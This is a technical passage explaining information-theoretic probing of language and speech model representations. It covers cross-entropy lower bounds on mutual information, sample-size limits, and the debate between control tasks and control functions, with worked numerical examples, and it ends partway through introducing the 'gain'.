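# Information-theoretic probing and the estimation of label probabilities from representations

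## What a probe is and what it estimates

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal states carry. A network that processes text computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for each word at each layer. To test whether these representations distinguish nouns from verbs, a researcher takes sentences in which human annotators have marked each word's part of speech, runs them through the network, and records each word's representation. The researcher then trains a separate classifier, usually a small one, to predict the part of speech from the representation alone. This classifier is called the probe, and the property it predicts is called the label. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

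Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these classifiers probes while studying image networks, and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to Köhn (2015) and Gupta et al. (2015), who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes, the simplest kind, as widely used.

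*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love" as examples. The English word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the context shows that it is a noun in both sentences, the subject of the first and the direct object of the second. "Blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second. A probe predicts a label y from a representation x. A contextual language model such as BERT computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, so "love" has a different representation in each sentence. A part-of-speech probe should label both vectors as nouns, while a probe for grammatical role should distinguish them. An older kind of word vector assigns one vector to each dictionary word regardless of context. Both occurrences of "blind" would then have the same x, and no part-of-speech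 probe could label both correctly.

### Why accuracy came to seem insufficient

The usual score for a probe is its accuracy, the share of words outside the training set that it labels correctly. Belinkov illustrates the basic difficulty of interpreting this score by asking whether 87.8 is high or low. The score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network, so it needs a point of comparison.

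A useful baseline for a probe is its accuracy on the same network with random weights, before any training. Probes on these untrained networks do surprisingly well. In Alain and Bengio's small network for recognising handwritten digits, passing the images through untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found a similar effect with text in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They probed LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, for parts of speech and for a much finer scheme of 1,327 grammatical tags. When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, an untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of their best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on the finer tags. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and worse than simply giving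 each word its most frequent tag.

Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained network scrambles its input but leaves the identities of neighbouring words recoverable from the vector, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which configurations of words go with which tags. They checked this by training probes to name a neighbouring word, and the probes did better on the untrained network's vectors than on those of any trained network.

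Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the comparison on ELMo, a pretrained language model, over a wider set of tasks. Their random version kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced every weight above them with random matrices. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, with the two right-hand columns taken at the first layer above the word vectors:

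| Task | Word vectors only | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |

In the table, the trained and random networks have similar accuracy on parts of speech and named entities but not on types of phrase, so accuracy can reflect training. Even the small gaps look small partly because accuracy is already close to 100%, and going from 95.7 to 97.8 removes about half of the remaining errors. But a figure like 97.8 doesn't measure what pretraining achieved, since most of that accuracy was available without any training above the word vectors.

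Later work confirms this with a formal test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared part-of-speech probes on each layer of BERT with probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies, and only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random ones. According to the paper, the other layers also hold part-of-speech information, but much of it comes from the word vectors and is preserved even by random layers. Some researchers now build this comparison into their definitions. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) attributes information to pretraining only where the probe outperforms one trained on a random network of the same architecture.

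Accuracy has other weaknesses. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that some probes score almost as well on labels drawn at random for each word as on the real labels, so a high score may reflect the probe's capacity to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, repeats this caution. When accuracy is near its maximum, the ranking of layers can also depend on chance. Voita and Titov trained the same probe on two layers of ELMo and got 97.48 and 97.31 with one random seed, then 97.38 and 97.48 with another, which reversed the ranking.

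A probe's score also stops reflecting changes in the model once it nears its ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes to separate morally loaded from neutral sentences at 37 points in the early training of an open language model. Mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there through step 36,000. The amount of noise the probes could tolerate kept changing after step 4,000, although Reblitz-Richardson attributes much of the later movement to changes in the size of the activations. Fine-tuning one model on three different collections of text gave a cleaner example. Probe accuracy peaked at 0.74 to 0.75 in all three versions, but noise tolerance differed.

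One problem with accuracy is that it depends only on which label the probe gives the highest probability. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Information-theoretic measures use the probabilities themselves and are expressed in bits.

### Entropy, mutual information and the cost of a wrong estimate

Let p stand for the true distribution of labels and representations. The entropy of the label is

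$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

The entropy of the label is the average number of bits of uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the representation. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that is always the same has an entropy of 0. With K possible labels, the entropy can't exceed log₂ K. For the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus, the maximum is about 5.49 bits, and the actual entropy is lower because some tags are far more common than others.

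Once the representation is known, the relevant distribution is p(y|x), the probability of each label given that x. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies probing as a query about exactly this distribution. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over representations:

$$H(Y|X) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y|x)\,\log_2 p(y|x)$$

The mutual information is the difference between the two:

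$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero when the representation is independent of the label, and it equals H(Y) when the representation determines the label. Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should estimate this quantity because it makes precise the informal question of how much information a representation contains about a property.

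A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose there are two labels, A and B. For half of the representations the probability of A is 0.9, and for the other half it is 0.1. Overall, A has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the labels are equally likely and

$$H(Y) = -0.5\log_2 0.5 - 0.5\log_2 0.5 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

After seeing any one representation, an observer faces a 0.9 to 0.1 split, in one direction or the other. Both directions leave the same uncertainty:

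$$H(Y|X) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The representation provides only a little over half of the available information, even though the best possible guesser is right 90% of the time here, because each occasional label with probability 0.1 carries 3.32 bits.

All of this assumes that the observer knows p(y|x). Suppose instead that the observer predicts with some other distribution, q(y|x). The average cost is then the cross-entropy, which can be estimated from N labelled examples:

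$$H_q(Y|X) = -\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log_2 q(y|x)\right] \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q(y_i|x_i)$$

Voita and Titov explain the unit with an example in which Alice sends labels to Bob. Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and both have agreed on q. The sum of −log₂ q(y|x) over the examples is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels, not counting the bits needed to tell him q. (Their paper swaps the letters p and q.) Most classifiers minimise this same quantity as their loss in training, although software usually reports it with natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

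Predicting with q can't be cheaper on average than predicting with p. For a given representation, the extra cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y|x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when q matches p. Averaged over representations, it fills the gap between the two entropies:

$$H_q(Y|X) = H(Y|X) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

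Substituting the cross-entropy for the conditional entropy therefore gives a figure for mutual information that is too low whenever q is wrong, apart from sampling error. In the two-label example, imagine four probes that all pick the likelier label every time and differ only in the probability they give it. Costs and information are in bits:

| q for the likelier label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | H(Y) minus cross-entropy |
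|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.795 | 0.326 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.998 | 0.529 | 0.002 |

Accuracy is the same for every probe, but the underconfident and overconfident probes all underestimate the information in the representation. The last probe's estimate is close to zero because, on one example in ten, it gives the correct label almost no probability and incurs a log loss of nearly 10 bits.

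### Standing in for a distribution that nobody observes

In the two-label example, p(y|x) was given. An annotated corpus contains only vectors paired with labels, such as noun or verb. It doesn't record that a given vector had a 0.9 chance of being a noun. Even when the label is uncertain, as with "duck" in "I saw her duck", the annotator normally writes down one answer. Pimentel and colleagues therefore treat the corpus as a sample from p and state that p itself is unknown.

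Counting the labels in a large corpus gives a good estimate of the overall label frequencies p(y). This doesn't work for p(y|x), because it would require many labels for the same x, and Pimentel and colleagues argue that a contextual network practically never produces the same vector for two different occurrences. Each x therefore appears once, with one label. Counting would assign that label a probability of 1, making the estimated conditional entropy zero for any representation, even a random one, and would give no prediction for a new vector. A usable estimate has to generalize from some representations to others, so it needs an assumption about how labels vary across the space of vectors, and q provides that assumption.

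An ordinary probe builds its q in two steps. It first computes a score for each label, a number that may be positive or negative. The linear probe of Alain and Bengio computes the scores as s = Wx + b, where training sets the matrix W and the vector b so as to minimise cross-entropy. Hewitt and Liang also used probes with one or two hidden layers, which bend the space before they score it. The second step is the same in each case. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

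$$q(y|x) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}$$

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. With two labels, scores of 2.197 and 0 become e^2.197 = 9 and e^0 = 1, which give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Scores of 4.595 and 0 give 0.99 and 0.01. Both sets of scores have the same top label, but in the two-label example the first recovers all 0.531 bits and the second only 0.323.

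The softmax ensures that q is a proper probability distribution, but how close q is to p depends entirely on the scores. The scores don't have to come from trained weights. *DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) studies representations through the distances between groups of labelled points, and the negative of a distance can also serve as a softmax score.

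## How a trained classifier gives a lower bound on mutual information

A probe's expected cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy of the label given the representation, plus the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities p to the probe's estimates q. Because this divergence is never negative, subtracting the cross-entropy from the entropy of the label gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the representation, for any estimate q.

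### Deriving the bound

The conditional entropy is the average of −log₂ p(y|x) over pairs of representation and label. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm doesn't change its value:

$$H(Y|X) = -\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log_2 p(y|x)\right] = -\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log_2\left(q(y|x)\cdot\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the average splits into two:

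$$H(Y|X) = -\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log_2 q(y|x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log_2\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\right]$$

The first average is the cross-entropy, and the second is the KL divergence averaged over representations. Subtracting H(Y|X) from H(Y) then gives

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H_q(Y|X) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right] \;\geq\; H(Y) - H_q(Y|X)$$

The inequality holds because the KL divergence is never negative. To see why, note that ln z is at most z − 1 for every positive z, and put z = q/p:

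$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y|x)\log_2\frac{q(y|x)}{p(y|x)} \leq \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\sum_y q(y|x) - \sum_y p(y|x)\right) \leq 0$$

This argument requires only that q's probabilities for a given x add up to 1. The bound therefore holds whether those probabilities come from a large neural network, a linear probe stopped halfway through training, a set of handwritten rules or a softmax over distances. Training only affects how close the bound comes to the true value.

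In the two-label example, the true split is 0.9 to 0.1 and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Suppose a slightly cautious probe gives the likelier label a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Its cross-entropy is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.8 - 0.1\log_2 0.2 = 0.290 + 0.232 = 0.522 \text{ bits}$$

so the bound is 1 − 0.522 = 0.478 bits. The missing 0.053 bits is the KL divergence, 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2). A probe that ignores the representation and always gives each label its overall frequency has a cross-entropy of exactly H(Y), which makes its bound 0. Worse probes, including extremely overconfident ones, give negative bounds, which are true but useless.

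The bound predates probing and is credited to Barber and Agakov (2003) in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), which notes that it is tractable when the entropy of the predicted variable is known. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) pairs it with an upper bound whose gap is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from q to p. Computing that upper bound requires the true density of representations for each label, which an annotated corpus doesn't supply.

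A probing study therefore can't directly measure its own KL term. But H(Y) is a crude upper bound on the mutual information, so the lower bound, H(Y) minus the cross-entropy, is too low by at most the cross-entropy. A cross-entropy of 0.2 bits leaves little room for error. If it is 2 bits, the probe could be missing a lot of information, or the representation might not contain it.

### Training and choosing the probe

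Pimentel and colleagues used the bound to estimate how much part-of-speech information multilingual BERT's representations carry in eleven languages. BERT splits many words into pieces, so they averaged the pieces' vectors to get one representation per word. They estimated H(Y) from the tag counts in each annotated corpus. Each corpus has 13 to 16 tags and thousands of words, so the estimate should be accurate to a few hundredths of a bit, even for Marathi, the smallest corpus.

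Their probe was a multilayer network ending in a softmax, with each hidden layer half as wide as the one before. For each estimate they trained 50 of these networks, randomly choosing settings such as the number of layers, the width and the dropout rate. (Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting.) They kept the network with the lowest cross-entropy on a validation set, then computed its cross-entropy on a separate test set and subtracted the result from H(Y). For English, H(Y) was 3.61 bits and the test cross-entropy was 0.23 bits, so apart from sampling error the mutual information lies between 3.38 and 3.61 bits.

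Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers estimating mutual information should use the best-performing probe available, whatever its size, because a lower cross-entropy always means a tighter bound. This goes against a common preference for simple probes, which was based on the idea that a simple probe can find linguistic structure in the representations but can't learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because, on their account, there is no difference between the two.

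Given that goal, the argument is sound. But Pimentel and colleagues head the passage "Bigger Probes are Better", which is broader than what they prove. A bigger network can overfit and do worse on new examples, and the procedure would then choose a smaller one. The procedure also compares only 50 networks, and one outside the search might have done better. The argument doesn't apply to a researcher who wants to know how easily a later computation could extract the information. They acknowledge that this is a separate question and leave it to future work.

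### What a finite test set adds

The inequality always holds for averages over the true distribution, but a test set gives an average over N examples, which can be higher or lower than the true one. For example, the cautious probe's loss is 0.322 bits when the likelier label occurs and 2.322 bits when the other does. In a test set of 100 examples, the less likely label occurs ten times on average. If it occurs only seven times, the measured cross-entropy is 0.462 bits and the apparent lower bound is 0.538 bits, which is above the true mutual information of 0.531 bits. A count of seven or fewer occurs in about one in five test sets of this size.

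The error shrinks as N grows. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) give a standard confidence interval for a cross-entropy measured on independent examples. If no single example can cost more than F bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured value is within

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true one. Suppose a probe never gives any label a probability below about 0.001, so that F is 10 bits. For 95% confidence, the 24,958 words in the English test set of Pimentel and colleagues give a margin of 0.09 bits. The 412 words of their Marathi test set give 0.67 bits. These margins are pessimistic about the losses, since most words cost a good probe far less than 10 bits. They are also optimistic in one respect, because words from the same sentence aren't independent.

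The interval requires that q be fixed before anyone looks at the test examples. If a probe is scored on its own training data, this condition fails and the result may not be a lower bound. For a network large enough to memorise every training vector, the apparent bound would be nearly H(Y). Choosing the best of 50 probes by their test scores would cause a milder version of the same problem, because the best score would be partly due to luck. This is why Pimentel and colleagues choose the probe on one set and score it on another.

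A simulation in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) shows the effect of computing an estimate on the data used for training. They built pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that share exactly 4 bits and trained neural networks to estimate this quantity, once from 256 pairs and once from 16,384. Their networks score pairs of vectors instead of predicting a label, but they can overfit in the same way. Estimates on the training data started too low and kept rising past 4 bits, and the curve did not visibly change as it crossed the true value. Estimates on held-out data rose, peaked and then fell as the networks overfitted. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose stopping at the held-out peak but reporting the training estimate at that point. In their tests this estimate was often close to the true value, but it is not guaranteed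 to be a lower bound.

Separate data also makes large probes practical. In *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator*, Lin, Sur and colleagues (2019) calculated how many examples are needed to get within 0.1 of an estimator's long-run value with 95% confidence. If one set of examples fits the network and another scores it, 10,742 scoring examples are enough for a network whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, regardless of the number of parameters. For a network of 10,000 parameters, they give a figure of 18,756,256 examples for MINE, an earlier method that uses the same data for fitting and scoring. McAllester and Stratos report an error in the theorem behind the larger figure, which makes the comparison less certain, but the smaller figure doesn't depend on that theorem. The smaller figure guarantees only an accurate score for the trained network, which may still be a poor approximation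 of p.

### A ceiling on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit on what any method can guarantee. They consider rules that take N samples and return a number which, with probability at least 0.99, doesn't exceed the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. They show that for N of at least 50, such a rule must return at most

$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with probability at least 0.96. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.) In bits, the ceiling is roughly 2 log₂ N + 7.2. Guaranteeing 100 bits of mutual information would take about 90 trillion samples.

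The proof uses the fact that mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. If a variable has an enormous number of possible values, nearly all of them rare, the rare values almost never repeat in N samples. McAllester and Stratos construct a second distribution by replacing the rare values with a much smaller set, so that the total number of values is proportional to N². These values also almost never repeat in N samples, by the same calculation as in the birthday paradox. The pattern of repeats looks the same in both cases, so no rule that relies on it can distinguish the distributions. The second distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N nats plus a constant, so a rule whose lower bound must hold for both can't give a higher bound than that for the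 first.

This limit matters for images, articles or sentences, whose entropy may run to hundreds of bits, but it barely matters for an ordinary probing label. With 45 part-of-speech tags, the mutual information can't exceed 5.49 bits, while the limit for only 50 samples is about 18.5 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the result as a requirement that the number of samples be exponential in the mutual information. For a label with 45 values, that exponential is at most 45.

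The difficult part of the theorem is showing that an entropy is large. When the label has few values, counting gives an accurate estimate of H(Y), and the held-out cross-entropy gives a reliable upper limit on H(Y|X). Subtracting that cross-entropy and a margin for sampling error from the estimate of H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information that holds with high confidence. When both variables are complicated, H(Y) also has to come from a fitted model. McAllester and Stratos took this approach to estimate about 55 bits of mutual information between English and German translations. They point out that the difference between two cross-entropies is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because each one overestimates an entropy.

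A small set of labels does not make q accurate, however. The representation still has hundreds of dimensions, and the labels may depend on it in a way that no probe has captured. McAllester and Stratos similarly argue, about cross-entropy in general, that nobody can rule out a far more powerful model that would reduce it dramatically. A high bound is therefore evidence that the representation contains the information, but a low bound may only mean that the probe failed to find it.

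### Why linear probes fall short

A linear probe can miss information completely. Suppose four equally common representations lie at the corners of a square, with label A at two opposite corners and label B at the other two. The representation determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no straight line separates the A corners from the B corners, and the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives both labels a probability of 0.5 everywhere, so its lower bound is 0 bits. A network with a hidden layer could recover the whole bit.

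Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, study this shortfall in theory and in a speech model. They prove that, for two equally common labels, a linear probe can come within e^(−d) nats of the true mutual information if some linear function is above 0 for every example of one label and below −d for every example of the other. The probe can be set up so that the correct label's score always exceeds the other label's by at least d. The softmax then gives a loss of at most ln(1 + e^(−d)), which is less than e^(−d). For d = 3, the error is at most about 0.07 bits.

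Choi and colleagues call d the margin and suggest it as a measure of how good a representation is. But d depends on the size of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles d without moving any of the data, so for perfectly separable labels, larger weights can make the error arbitrarily small. The distance between the two groups matters when training or regularisation keeps the weights small. The theorem also doesn't cover labels that overlap, as most real ones do.

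They used XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model trained on many languages, and recordings in six of those languages. They cut out individual words, fed them to the model and averaged each layer's vectors over time. The labels were 76 words in one task and 99 phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, in another. They compared a linear probe, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and a probe consisting of all the model's remaining layers, retrained for the task. Retraining the upper layers is normally called fine-tuning, but with respect to the layer below them it is another way of producing q, so the same bound applies.

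On the word task, at the layers where Choi and colleagues compared all three methods, fine-tuning gave the highest estimates, followed by the hidden-layer probe and then the linear probe. The linear estimates peaked in the middle of the model, while fine-tuning recovered more information at every layer. They conclude that the later layers retain word information in a form that a linear probe can't use. They argue that the peak can't reflect a true increase, since by the data-processing inequality later layers can't add information about the label. But that inequality applies to a layer's full output, and the linear probe received only averages over time. The average at one layer isn't a function of the average at the layer below, so some of the rise could be real. The comparison between probes is stronger evidence because it shows that the linear bound is loose.

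The size of this effect depends on the task. The peak faded when Choi and colleagues kept only words with more examples, which left fewer and more evenly distributed labels, and it didn't appear for phonemes. In the earlier layers, fine-tuning was slightly less accurate than the linear probe but gave a higher estimate of mutual information.

Liu, Yeh and Glass (2024), in *Revisiting Self-supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective*, found much smaller differences. They estimated phoneme information in the last layer of seven speech models, once with a linear probe and once with a three-layer network. The linear bounds ranged from 3.50 to 3.87 bits, and the three-layer network raised them by 0.02 to 0.07 bits. For this label and these layers, a linear probe recovers nearly everything that the larger one does. Both bounds could still be well below the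 true value, since both probes could miss the same information.

### Phoneme information in noisy speech

*Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2026) uses the bound to measure how much phoneme information speech representations keep when the input is noisy. Models such as HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2 learn these representations from large amounts of mostly clean audio. Engineers often feed the representations into noise-removal systems, hoping that they carry the content of the speech.

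Han and colleagues took the smaller "Base" version of each model and mixed recorded environmental sounds into clean read speech at seven levels. These ranged from −10 decibels, where the noise had ten times the power of the speech, to 20 decibels, where the speech had a hundred times the power of the noise. The probe had to identify the phoneme from the representation of a short stretch of audio. They took the method from Liu and colleagues and describe it as using a linear probe, but for the noise analysis they trained a three-layer network. They tested it on speech and noises that were not in its training data.

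The bound fell at every layer as the noise increased. It was highest in layers 9 to 11 of 12, as earlier studies had found for clean speech, and these layers also kept more phoneme information than the others under noise. Noise can't add information about the phonemes, so a fall is expected, but its size is harder to interpret because the cross-entropy rises both when the representation contains less information and when the probe approximates p less well.

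Han and colleagues then used the bound as a training objective. Noise-removal systems commonly combine a model's layers in a weighted sum and learn the weights by making the output sound like the clean recording. Han and colleagues instead trained the weights with a linear probe to maximise phoneme information, and froze them before training the rest of the system. To test this, they ran a speech recogniser on the cleaned audio and measured the share of words it got wrong.

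| Model | Bound, one upper layer | Bound, weights trained for sound | Bound, weights trained for phonemes | Word errors, sound | Word errors, phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 3.47 | 3.30 | 3.49 | 6.63% | 6.09% |
| WavLM | 3.57 | 3.47 | 3.61 | 6.02% | 5.96% |
| wav2vec 2 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 3.32 | 6.25% | 6.49% |

Training for phonemes raised the bound for all three models, but it clearly reduced word errors only for HuBERT. The change for WavLM was tiny, and wav2vec 2 got worse. Han and colleagues attribute wav2vec 2's result to its lower and flatter distribution of phoneme information across layers. A plain spectrogram, which records the energy at each frequency over time, had a bound of only 1.05 yet gave a word error rate of 6.49%, lower than the 7.10% from HuBERT's layer 11. The bound measures what a probe can predict from one short stretch of audio at a time, whereas the noise-removal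 system also receives the noisy recording and can combine evidence across it.

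## Control tasks, control functions and the data-processing argument

Low cross-entropy on held-out data is evidence that a representation carries information about a label, but it doesn't show how much the network did to make that information easy to use. Hewitt and Liang raise this concern when they ask whether a probe has just learned the task. They note that if a representation preserves the whole input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, a part-of-speech probe could identify the word from its vector and look up the word's usual tag in a table stored in the probe's weights. It would score well even if the network had only copied the word.

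### Random labels as a test of memorisation

Hewitt and Liang measure this ability by training the same kind of probe on a control task. They assign a random tag to each distinct word, or word type, and give every occurrence of the word that tag. "Love" might be tagged as a preposition throughout the corpus, and "blind" as a plural noun. They draw the 45 tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the mix of labels stays about the same. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and remember the word's tag. It can only guess for words that aren't in the training set.

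Their other task is to predict which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The label is a position, and sentences differ in length, so the control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: the word attaches to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These results, in per cent, are for the first layer of ELMo above its word vectors. The simpler probe is linear for parts of speech and bilinear (the equivalent for pairs of words) for dependencies.

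| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small improvement may come from the probe's capacity rather than from the representation. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, didn't help, and at a rate of 0.4 the probe memorised slightly more. The negative selectivity for dependencies partly reflects how hard each task is, because the control task has only three rules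 and the real task is a hard parsing problem.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe tags parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity is 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there rely on it more. They also probed an untrained network run on top of ELMo's word vectors. The probe's accuracy was 96.3%, almost the same as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

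*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the standard baseline and treats a high value as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That reading assumes that accuracy on random labels measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the assumption on GPT-2, a language model that reads from left to right. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which adds a question to the sentence and trains a short prefix of vectors that steers GPT-2 towards outputting the tag. They then repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Accuracies are in per cent:

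| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

On the random network, prompting did barely better than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns little by itself. It looks like the best of the three methods by this test, but its selectivity on the trained network was the lowest, at 19.80, against 40.81 for the linear probe. Random-tag accuracy fell, for example from 69.58% to 45.71% with the hidden-layer probe, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that it depends on the representation as well as the probe.

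A control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so a vector that identifies the word also determines its tag. The mutual information between the representation and the control label then equals the label's entropy. But the representation doesn't contain the arbitrary mapping from words to tags, so the probe must store it. Low control accuracy can mean that the probe has too little capacity to store the mapping, or that it cannot reliably identify the word from the vector.

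Researchers can also build a control around a token's position instead of the word itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning succeed when patched (copied into another run). Earlier positions succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still exploit position, but not any other difference between successful and failed states. The paper scores each probe by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one. At the layers in the main analysis, all 50 probes scored higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, by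 an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### The objection to penalising memorisation

Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy because a probe can learn a task only if the representation contains information about the label. If the two had no mutual information, no probe could predict new examples better than the overall label frequencies do, except by luck. A probe that predicts well has therefore learned the task by using information in the representation.

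Pimentel and colleagues also dispute the design of the control task. In real language, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The best solution is therefore a lookup table with no trained parameters. It returns the tag each word had in the training set, and the most common tag for unseen words. If 3% of the test words are unseen and the most common tag is right for 15% of those, the table's accuracy is 97% + 0.45%, or about 97.5%.

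A researcher who maximises selectivity will therefore favour probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorising should count against a probe, since people have to memorise words to know a language. Penalising memorisation may discard real linguistic information along with the artificial kind.

The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang found that their hidden-layer probe often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspected that the hidden-layer probe was combining separate traces of "plural" and "proper noun" in a way that misrepresents ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probe was more accurate overall, so misreadings must be more common with the simpler one. They are right about the number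 of errors, but they don't address whether the probe's combination of features reflects anything in the network.

The objection holds for estimating mutual information, where only the tightness of the bound matters. But when the question is whether the network has separated nouns from verbs so that a simple function can tell them apart, a probe's ability to memorise labels word by word is a confound, and selectivity is a rough attempt to detect it. Voita and Titov later measured description length on the same control tasks to avoid tuning the probe.

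### Control functions and the gain

Pimentel and colleagues agree that a probing result needs a baseline, but they change the representation rather than the labels. A control function c takes a representation x and returns something simpler. Their control functions first identify the word that x stands for, then look up a fixed vector for that word. The vector is the same for every occurrence of "love", so it contains no information about the surrounding sentence.

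The data-processing inequality guarantees that this can't add information about the label:

$$I(X;Y) \geq I(c(X);Y)$$

The difference is the gain, the number of bits about the label that the full representation has and the simplified one lacks:

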